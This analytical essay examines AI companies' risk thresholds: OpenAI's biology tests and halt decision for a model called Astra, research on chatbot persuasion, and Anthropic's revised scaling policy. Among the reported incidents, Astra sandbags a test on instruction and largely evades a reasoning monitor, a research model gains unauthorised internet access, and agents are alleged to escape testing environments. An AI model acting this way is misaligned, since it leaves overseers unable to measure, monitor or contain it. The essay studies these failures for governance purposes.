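OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer because a model that refuses may know the answer, and an attacker might get past the refusal. Without this rule, Astra would be below the cut-off on the tacit knowledge test. Its scores on that test are equivalent to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals out of 60 questions, so it got about 86 per cent of the questions it answered right. If it had answered every question, it would probably still have been above the cut-off, unless the ones it refused were much harder than the rest.

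For three of the tests, OpenAI set the cut-off at the score of an expert who does better than 80 per cent of other experts. But its own example of meaningful help is the sort of information a novice could get by talking directly to an expert. An average expert would greatly help most novices, so by that standard the cut-offs are too high. The laboratory trial suggests they may instead be too low, because models that outscored experts on tests did little to help beginners in practice. The tests measure something different from the help the threshold describes, so no cut-off would make them a good substitute for a human trial.

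Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, was less tentative. It stated in September that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, which puts it over the company's lower threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI now apply strong biological safeguards to models of this kind, but OpenAI still describes the danger as a possibility, while Anthropic says its model has the capability.

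Neither company has placed a model at its upper level. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that its September model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra High in September and gave the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubted that the November models deserved a Critical rating, but wrote that he was "not so confident that they don't".

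### How OpenAI tests for Critical

The Critical threshold in biology covers models that help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that complete the whole process without human help. OpenAI thinks creative ideas and biological design are among the main obstacles, so it ran four design tests on Astra in which a model predicts the results of real experiments. Astra scored below the cut-off on all four. Two of the tests had a cut-off of 0.60. On one, Astra scored 0.528 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.529. On the other, Astra scored 0.40, up from Sol's 0.30.

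These results suggest that Astra isn't exceptionally good at biological design, but the cut-offs are little more than informed guesses. OpenAI wrote that setting them was difficult for three of the tests, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The tests also measure only the predictions the model makes when given data and software, while the definition is about what an expert could do with the model's help. A model that predicts badly might still save an expert months by reading the literature, writing code or running better prediction tools.

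A test that OpenAI retired in September shows that a score can be a poor guide to a model's ability. The model had to pick, from each group of five designed proteins, the one that would attach to its target. Astra scored zero. Random guessing would score 20 per cent if the guesser knew that each group had one right answer, but OpenAI hadn't told the model how many there were. Some earlier versions of the model worked out the number from a label that OpenAI had accidentally left in the test. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins designed by its GPT-6 models attached to five targets. Nobody would have predicted this result from a score of zero, although designing a useful protein is a long way from designing a weapon.

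A model could also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When Astra was also told to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance. There is no evidence that Astra held back on the biology tests, and Mowshowitz worries more about the general possibility than about these particular scores. But that possibility weakens any argument for safety that depends on a low score.

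OpenAI's newer tests are closer to real research. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes two of them. In the first, a model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments. The second measures how much of a simulated laboratory project a model can carry out alone, using harmless organisms. This second test bears on the automation route to Critical, which the four design tests don't cover. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 more tasks based on raw experimental data, because the tidy images in scientific papers leave out much of the ambiguity of laboratory work. All of these still test the model, not a person using it.

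### Help for people who already have training

In 2025, OpenAI removed the lower risk levels that covered help to experts. A model that helps only trained people with known agents is now neither High nor Critical, no matter how much it helps them.

The evidence on uplift makes this omission look worse than it did at the time. Trained people can spot a model's mistakes and already have the manual skills that Active Site's beginners lacked, so a knowledgeable but unreliable assistant probably helps them most. Some of the newest abilities are also useful mainly to specialists. SecureBio tested how well models could rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 83 per cent of the published performance, up from 69 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and matched or beat the original tools on some tasks.

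For now, the gap has a limited effect on general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI already treats its leading models as High because they might help novices, so its filters apply to trained users too. The gap matters more for specialized tools that a beginner couldn't operate.

The exceptions companies make to their safeguards also matter. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, which doesn't have all of Fable's biological safeguards. Such programs are valuable because biologists need help with many things that a cautious filter would block. But they give the most permissive models to the people who could do the most with them. The High threshold concerns novices and doesn't define how much help is too much for these users, so preventing misuse depends almost entirely on vetting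 them.

SecureBio found a related weakness before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. With the separate filters turned off, as they might be for a trusted customer, an early version refused only 2.1 per cent of requests for help with evading the safety checks on orders of synthetic DNA. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. No threshold for expert uplift prompted this correction. It happened because an outside group tested the model without its filters and reported what it found.

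OpenAI originally gave reasons for worrying less about experts, and there are far fewer experts than novices. This justifies treating expert uplift more lightly, but not leaving it without any risk level. A lower level for expert uplift could require a company to measure it and keep closer records of approved users, without blocking their work.

### A trial that could settle the dispute

The most useful next study would repeat Active Site's trial with current models and many more people. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed without AI, the standard sample-size formula gives about 320 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling, and about 1,600 for the same chance of detecting a rise to 1.4 times that rate. Groups of 320 would be about four times the size of Active Site's, which would be expensive, but the companies involved could easily afford it. Groups of 1,600 are probably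 impractical, so to detect the smaller increase it would be better to give participants more time or choose harmless tasks that more of them can finish.

One group should use the internet without AI, and another the best current model without its safeguards. A third could use a model from mid-2025, to show whether the large gains on written tests since then have made any difference in the laboratory. Participants would need proper practice with the models first, because a real attacker would have time to learn. A parallel trial should recruit people with a few years of laboratory training, since nobody has published a large hands-on study of how much AI helps them.

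Researchers and companies would also have to agree beforehand on how much help counts as meaningful. They might decide, for example, that doubling the completion rate is enough to make a model High. If current models fell clearly short of that, OpenAI would have good reason to relax its biological safeguards, and it would be hard to argue that High is set too high for novices. If current models tripled the rate, the precautions of 2025 would look wise, and companies would need to consider whether the same protections are still enough. If trained people gained much more than beginners, the most urgent fix would be to add the missing level for expert uplift.

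Without such an agreement, each side could read almost any result as support for its view. Hong and colleagues call an uplift of 1.4 "modest", but someone who expects many attempted attacks could reasonably call it alarming. OpenAI has said that laboratory studies might change Astra's rating, and that statement would be far more useful if OpenAI also published what result would change the rating.

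## Persuasion: whether it belongs among severe risks

Persuasion is easier to test on people than hacking or biology. Researchers can have a model argue with volunteers, ask the volunteers' opinions before and after, and publish the whole method without helping anyone build a weapon. Even so, the leading companies disagree about whether persuasion needs a threshold. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation to its framework that September.

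### Why OpenAI dropped it

OpenAI rated its o1 model Medium for persuasion, one level below High. When it later rewrote its safety framework, the company said it would stop assessing models for persuasion risk before releasing them (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). It relies instead on usage rules, investigations of misuse and society-wide measures.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which of its five criteria they fail. It pointed to its definition of severe harm, which may be enough to exclude most persuasion. An influence campaign that put the wrong candidate in office would be a disaster for a democracy, but it might kill nobody, and its cost would be hard to state in dollars. To count it as severe harm, an analyst would have to trace how the election could lead to further harm, such as a war.

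OpenAI could still have made persuasion one of its research categories, which don't have to meet the five criteria. It didn't, but its research category for models that act alone for long periods includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed", which means tricking people into giving up passwords or access. OpenAI therefore studies persuasion as a step in an attack, but not as a severe danger in itself.

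Experts disagreed about the decision. One AI safety researcher, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, thought it was reasonable to rely on terms of service. He said persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings, thought OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to some people, such as children or those under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies dropping risks "just as AI systems seem to be inching up on" them. o1's Medium rating gives Bogen's worry some support, although Medium meant only that a model was about as persuasive as typical human writing.

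### Why Google DeepMind added it

Google DeepMind's level covers systematic, substantial changes in belief and behavior that could be expected to cause severe harm. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) distinguishes the harm of manipulation itself, which gets around people's reasoning, from the harm it can lead to. The framework covers only the resulting harm, but this includes economic, physical and psychological harm as well as "democratic degradation", so a manipulated election could count even if nobody died.

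Google DeepMind accepts much of the case for leaving persuasion out of the severe risks, but it still sets a level for manipulation. Its current framework says that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society has workable defenses against large-scale misuse. It treats these points as reasons against very expensive security, and recommends the same security for this level as for its cyber level. It also calls the level exploratory and the research nascent, and it has not set a lower tracked level for manipulation, though it has set one for weapons.

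This seems a better use of the same facts. Society has time to respond to a slow harm only if somebody is measuring it. When a danger is uncertain, a company can set a threshold that mainly triggers study, with little effect on its customers.

European rules have pushed companies the same way. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example document from an organization that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice. A later version (METR, 2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four primary risks, alongside cyberattack, weapons and loss of control. It defines systemic risk to include large-scale harm to "fundamental rights, or society at large". The European rules probably explain why OpenAI's compliance framework of May 2026 covers manipulation while its Preparedness Framework doesn't.

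### How persuasive the models are

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of political persuasion by chatbots, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Making the model bigger or tailoring its arguments to each person had smaller effects. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, according to a check of 466,769 of their claims.

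These percentages are relative, so if an ordinary model moved opinion by 8 points on a 100-point scale, a 51 per cent improvement would raise that to about 12. Even so, a company that tests only the ordinary version of its model could badly underestimate how persuasive a well-funded campaign could make it. And because size mattered less than training, a campaign may not need a frontier model.

Also in 2025, Lin and colleagues ran experiments with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. They found that chatbots could persuade voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence, according to the summary in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026).

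None of this showed how AI compares with people who are good at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested that in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. The researchers compared the changes in their ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

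| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points. The 56 human debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. No individual human persuader did reliably better than the AI average.

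The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

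This is less mysterious than a superhuman power over minds, but in one way it is more worrying. A developer can train a model to stay accurate, but if listeners can't spot false claims, a campaign can use a model that lies without being penalized in the conversation itself.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a non-political chat, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. That is a large advantage in fundraising, but giving a few pence to a good cause is very different from acting against one's own interests.

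### What Google's tests measure

Akbulut and colleagues at Google ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investments and dietary supplements. Some participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to a model that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive them. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments. Participants could then act on their views, for example by signing a petition or staking a small bonus on an investment.

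In the policy studies, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of its replies when told to, and in 8.8 per cent when not. Both versions changed more minds than the cards, but the two versions did not differ significantly. In the investment studies, the model with manipulative instructions did better on only one of four measures. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views. In the health studies, the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs that people already held.

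This creates a problem for a threshold that covers only *manipulation*. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts an AI that gives someone facts for a health decision with one that frightens them into a bad choice. Companies should prevent the second, but the experiments suggest that facts are often at least as effective as fear. A campaign with a hidden sponsor could use a polite model to bombard voters with accurate, carefully selected facts, and a filter for threats and appeals to guilt would miss it.

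In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro reached neither Google DeepMind's level for manipulation nor the alert threshold below it. Google reported that the model was more effective than the non-AI comparison but showed "no significant uplift versus prior models". *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that the model's successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached no additional alert thresholds, so it also stayed below the one for manipulation. Both models came before Gemini 4, so these ratings are a weak guide to what Google's newest models can do.

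The comparison with the cards is more useful than the one with earlier models, because the cards are a fixed baseline.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI systems, including the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, against human experts. Google's level is therefore probably well above "more persuasive than a champion debater". That may be right, because the level depends on severe harm, not just skill. But nobody can ethically run the experiment that would show where severe harm begins. Akbulut and colleagues write that researchers can't defend causing real harm to participants, so their tests used invented supplements and bonuses of a few dollars. Google has to extrapolate from those to elections and life savings. This is harder because the results varied by topic and country. Participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures.

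Google plans to test more sensitive situations, including conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, and to study audio, video and AI agents.

### Whether persuasion can be undone

Mowshowitz could find only one technical reason for excluding persuasion from OpenAI's framework, which is that the framework covers only harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy. He agrees that if people can deal with a harm after it starts, that is a good reason to leave it out, but he objects that persuasion can remove their will to deal with it. People who have been persuaded don't see a harm that needs repairing, and they may resist anyone who tries to repair it. A sufficiently persuasive model could also convince its testers, and perhaps other AI systems, that it wasn't persuasive. He thinks this problem starts well below the old Critical level.

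People can be persuaded to defend someone who is exploiting them, as cult members often do, but the best evidence on chatbots suggests that most of their persuasive effect fades without anyone trying to reverse it. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from their policy experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

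These participants had only brief contact with the AI, though. Daily conversations with the same assistant might reinforce a new opinion before it fades, and no study cited here has tested that over months. Mowshowitz also worries about much more persuasive future models. Experiments on current models can't refute that worry, but a company can't decide where to set a threshold from the worry alone.

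A stronger defense of OpenAI's position is that nobody has shown how persuasion would lead to mass harm. In biology, the route is fairly clear, because a person could get help from a model, make a biological agent, and release it. For persuasion, an analyst would have to say who persuades whom to do what, and why opponents, journalists and courts all fail to stop it. Political persuasion also usually has an opposing side, which can use the same models.

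The difficulty with this defense is that OpenAI's framework requires only a plausible route in other domains, not a demonstrated one. Nobody has demonstrated an AI-enabled pandemic, for example. An AI that helped a demagogue start a war, or convinced millions of people to refuse a vaccine during an epidemic, would be a plausible route to thousands of deaths. Those routes are vaguer than the biological one, so it is reasonable to give them a lower priority. But their vagueness is a reason to research them, and OpenAI has a list for risks that need research.

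### Whether anyone could have tested the 2023 levels

If OpenAI had kept its 2023 levels, it would now have to decide whether its models were as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", the standard for High. The model in the 2026 experiments was clearly more persuasive than a conversation with a random person, the comparison for Medium. Whether it reached High depends on what "country-wide change agent" means.

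An AI could outperform people who have changed a country's politics, such as party leaders or the founders of successful movements, in text conversations without being able to do what they did. Such a comparison is one possible test, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that politicians might do better than the persuaders they tested. But it would leave out most of what makes leaders effective. Martin Luther King Jr. changed the United States with an organization, a reputation, and years of speeches and marches, and he might have been no better than a good debater in a 14-minute anonymous chat.

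The alternative is to define High by results, for example as the ability to move national opinion on an issue by five points for a year. This is closer to what the phrase suggests, but it would measure the campaign's budget and access to the public as much as the model. Researchers also couldn't run the test without manipulating a country's public opinion. So the High level could have supported a useful debate, but two independent evaluators probably wouldn't have reached the same result.

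The Critical level concerned persuading "almost anyone" to act against their interest, so the relevant figure is the share of people who resist. An average shift in opinion is a very poor measure of that share. A model that moves the average by 13 points may have moved everyone by 13 points, or a quarter of people by 52 points and the rest not at all, and neither pattern would make it Critical.

By that measure, current models appear to be far from Critical. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group. More than half of the opponents were not persuaded to support the policy, even though debaters had picked it because it was easy to argue for and the AI was only asking them to change a number on a survey. People would presumably resist much more if the model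 asked them to hand over their savings.

This suggests that evaluators could have used harmless tests to show that a model falls short of the Critical level, even though nobody can ethically confirm that a model meets it. If a large share of people refuse a small, safe request from a model, that model can't persuade nearly everyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI could have kept a test like this at modest expense. If almost nobody refused, it could have treated the model as possibly Critical.

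### A billion users or a few people

A small effect on a very large number of people can matter more than a large effect on a few. Suppose 50 million of a chatbot's users vote in a national election, and it switches one in every 500 of their votes from one candidate to the other. That would move 100,000 votes and change the margin by 200,000, which is enough to decide a very close race. A model that convinced everyone who talked to it would have less effect if a campaign could get only 10,000 voters to do so.

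Hackenburg and colleagues think reach may matter more than skill, because the amount of exposure messages get varies far more than how persuasive they are. AI makes it easy to offer voters a conversation, but it doesn't make them want to have one. The participants in these studies were paid to spend 14 minutes discussing a policy with a stranger, and most people give a political message much less time.

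An outside attacker therefore faces a serious obstacle that a chatbot's developer doesn't. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to the leading chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build them could influence a political contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A government could do the same by pressuring such a company. OpenAI's usual protections against misuse don't address this danger, because the company itself would be the source. Outside researchers would need to test popular models regularly for political slant, whatever capability level they had reached.

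Severe harm, as OpenAI defines it, is more likely to come from a large effect on a few people. A model that persuaded one engineer to disable the safety systems at a chemical plant, or one employee to copy the weights of a dangerous AI model, could contribute to a catastrophe without changing public opinion. It could also influence the people who decide whether a model is safe. The experiments are weak evidence about this risk because they measured average effects on volunteers who had nothing to protect. An engineer with security training would probably be harder to persuade than a survey participant, but an attacker could try hundreds of engineers and would need only one to agree.

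## What companies did when a level was reached

A risk level makes people safer only if a company acts differently once a model reaches it. The strictest consequence in OpenAI's 2025 framework applied at Critical, where the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. This requirement was first tested in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity.

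### How OpenAI handled Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls and continued the work that did. The controls included isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights.

The July break-in at Hugging Face had already exposed the risk of testing powerful models internally, and OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks. Some of the delay was therefore unrelated to Astra's rating.

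| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the July incident | Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's | To secure its research systems |
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that fell short of the new controls | It could not rule out a Critical rating |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra | New safety and security requirements were in place |
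| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient | Further tests |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with its strongest cyber functions limited to a small group of testers | The safeguards were sufficient |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Monitors caught a research model gaining limited internet access |

The last row comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, which summarizes a statement that OpenAI published in November.

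Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risk. The slowdown held up work within OpenAI, which said on 18 August that a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research going first. But the company had not announced a release date for Astra before the pause, so outsiders can't tell how much the pause delayed its release.

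Reaching the level also changed how OpenAI monitored the model. OpenAI had previously mainly monitored employees' use of frontier models and the largest training runs. After the July incident, it began to require monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results. From 7 August it monitored all use of Astra with tools, which is the clearest case of the rating itself, rather than the July incident, changing what OpenAI did. If the monitoring system reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

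### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

OpenAI had not published a Critical standard when it reached its August conclusion. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it didn't do so. The framework's appendix on safeguards covers only the High standard.

OpenAI's announcement of 1 September comes closest to a public Critical standard. In it, OpenAI said that safeguards for a model like Astra must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in critical systems or attacking hardened targets, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI gave no test for whether a safeguard meets these goals. It published them four days after it restarted the large training run and two days before it released Astra.

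OpenAI could reply that the rule requires it to *specify* a standard, not to publish one. It listed its new security controls on 7 August, the same day it announced that Astra might be Critical, and it may have written more detailed requirements in private. It could also point out that Astra did not formally become Critical until September. If those replies are right, OpenAI broke no promise, but its toughest rule was very easy to satisfy, because a company could end a halt on the day it began by writing a list of controls.

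On a stricter reading, the rule required OpenAI to stop developing Astra until it had a full standard covering misuse, security and the model's own behavior, and OpenAI didn't stop. It probably followed the rule's purpose more closely than its wording, because it stopped the work it considered insecure and continued work that met the new controls. A total halt might also have stopped the tests OpenAI needed to learn how dangerous Astra was. But OpenAI could easily have written an exception for testing into the rule, and it had 16 months to do so.

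Coggins and colleagues had argued in 2025 that the framework doesn't guarantee any mitigation of risk, partly because it allows OpenAI's chief executive to release even very dangerous models. The text supports them on this point, since it gives the chief executive all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". Astra illustrates their argument, because OpenAI decided for itself what "halt" required, even though the word was about as definite as the framework's language gets. The framework can still offer some protection without guaranteeing it. OpenAI delayed Astra and restricted it, at considerable cost, when it could have argued that the evidence for Critical was too thin.

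It is also unclear whether anyone else could have enforced the halt, since OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current law.

### Whether the safeguards were enough

OpenAI's case for releasing Astra rested on several layers of protection. The model refuses dangerous requests, separate classifiers look for misuse, and staff investigate suspicious activity afterward. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk get a version that refuses more requests. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard release won't write a proof-of-concept exploit. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* quotes Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that the withheld abilities would help defenders but "could also make attackers more effective" without appropriate safeguards.

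Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to get around its safeguards, the only figure OpenAI gave for its resistance to misuse. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and repeated attempts give OpenAI more chances to notice and ban the account. The refusals alone therefore can't justify the release. Much depends on how well the other layers of protection work, but OpenAI's announcement gave no comparable figure for those. OpenAI also said that a new round of adversarial testing was still under way, although it had already concluded that the safeguards were sufficient.

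For harm by the model itself, OpenAI relied partly on its own simulations, which AISI's less favorable results later made less reassuring.

Before Astra existed, Zach Stein-Perlman complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the High standard for safeguards "doesn't really say anything", because sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right goal at any dangerous level. The Astra decision supports his criticism. OpenAI used the same phrase, "sufficiently minimize", for its first Critical model as for its High ones, so the phrase doesn't indicate how much stronger the safeguards had to be. Zvi Mowshowitz had also doubted that refusals, monitoring and identity checks would be enough even for High models. OpenAI improved all three for Astra but did not replace them with a different kind of protection.

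In November, California sued OpenAI over alleged escapes by its AI agents from testing environments, EconoTimes reported. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said there were at least 80 such incidents, and the state wants a court to order safeguards. The suit is about OpenAI's testing and doesn't show that the public version of Astra is unsafe, but a model rated Critical needs protection during development too.

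The pause of 20 September gives some support to each side. Less than three weeks after Astra's release, a research model found a way through a configuration error that OpenAI's new controls had missed. But the monitors caught it, and OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models for 11 days. By November, according to EconoTimes, the company could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. A published Critical standard would need more checkable figures like this one.

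### The release rule OpenAI gave up

Until 2025, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with its safeguards on. The company then dropped that test, calling it a "flawed approach," and had its Safety Advisory Group judge the safeguards instead.

Astra shows roughly how much the change matters. The public version refuses to write exploits, so it would presumably have scored badly on tests that ask for them and might have passed the 2023 rule easily. OpenAI might have had trouble with the version it offers through Daybreak Blue, its program for vetted defenders. Its published results for Astra on recently disclosed browser flaws reflect what the model can do with that access, and they are far above Medium, so OpenAI could not have offered defenders this version unless it had counted the vetting itself as a safeguard.

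So the 2023 rule could have approved the riskier of the two releases and blocked the more useful one. OpenAI was right to replace the test. The old rule's one advantage was that anybody could see whether a model had passed.

The 2025 process could have kept that advantage. For each way a model might cause severe harm, OpenAI is supposed to identify safeguards, decide how to measure them and set an "efficacy threshold". But when it announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, it reported the refusal rate without stating a required rate, so a reader can't tell whether Astra passed comfortably, barely passed, or had no fixed pass mark.

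### When a rival moves first

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without similar ones, but it must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. This exception follows from the idea of marginal risk.

The requirement to make the change public is a check on the company, which may not want to announce that it is becoming less careful.

The other conditions require OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival and not to meaningfully raise the overall risk. They are easiest to meet when the rival has no safeguards. Almost any protection would be stricter than those on an open model that anyone can download and modify, and once such a model is available, it is easier to argue that another source of the same help adds little risk. If open models reach Astra's abilities in early 2027, as AISI's estimate of their lag would suggest, OpenAI could have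 a plausible case for relaxing its cyber safeguards within months of imposing them. It would still have to consider that many attackers lack the computers or the patience to run a large open model.

OpenAI did not invoke this exception in its announcements about Astra. But its framework also lets it take rivals into account without a public statement. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, one of the things it considers is "the baseline risk from other deployments". A careless rival could therefore influence a release decision even if OpenAI never invokes the exception.

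### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Anthropic gave up a similar promise before it was tested. Its earlier policy implied that the company would pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic removed that language in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

One reason was that Anthropic had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act. Instead, its models approached some thresholds without clearly passing them. In biology, they did well on most quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that it was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are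 available by the time such trials finish. The company added safeguards as a precaution, but because it was unsure of the risk, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

Anthropic's other reasons were that governments had moved slowly and that it expected that it could not, on its own, meet some of the requirements for future models. Its example was a RAND security standard meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND itself described meeting this standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its old structure by making the higher standards easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

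Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's own commitments from its advice to the industry. It also requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding safety goals on which it publicly grades itself. The goals include finding new ways to secure its systems and using AI to search records of its development work for signs of sabotage.

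Williams and Freund give the clearest independent account of the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), though the views are their own. They point out that Anthropic's old promise was always conditional. The first version of the policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. The second allowed this whenever another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, much like OpenAI's exception. Under both versions, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead.

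Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended it in a detailed post. According to Williams and Freund, he acknowledged that moving away from the implied promise to pause was the biggest change. He stressed how much effort the existing protections had taken, and thought sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

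Anthropic also thought the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Harsh consequences can raise a threshold in practice, because the people applying it will want stronger evidence that a model has crossed it. OpenAI had the same incentive with Astra and declared it Critical anyway, but the company might have been slower to do so if "halt" had clearly meant stopping all work.

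Williams and Freund were "rather negative" at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic probably would not have paused under the old policy, and that it is better to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise it would break. They also value the reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They still worry that the company mostly grades itself, and that other developers will weaken their own promises without adding any transparency. They also wrote that if the problem really requires collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. The legislation that Amodei proposed in November addresses part of that complaint.

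A company's promise to pause gives employees, journalists and investors something to hold it to, even if the wording contains an exception. Honesty about that promise is valuable, but it doesn't serve the same purpose. Williams and Freund note that a report calling the risk unacceptable while defending a release won't get the same reaction as a pause.

Anthropic also raised one of its thresholds in the rewrite. The earlier policy had two levels for automating AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up progress. Version 3.0 has a single threshold, which a model reaches if it could compress two years of past progress into one. Anthropic had already been interpreting the higher level this way. In the same month, the company admitted that it was getting hard to rule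 out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating research. The change may have replaced an ambiguous threshold with a better one, removed a threshold just as a model was about to cross it, or both.

The rewrite also removed references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had previously said it was actively assessing. Six weeks later, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a restricted launch. A company can therefore be cautious without a threshold, but the public has no way to predict when it will be.

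### OpenAI's team and its unfinished rewrite

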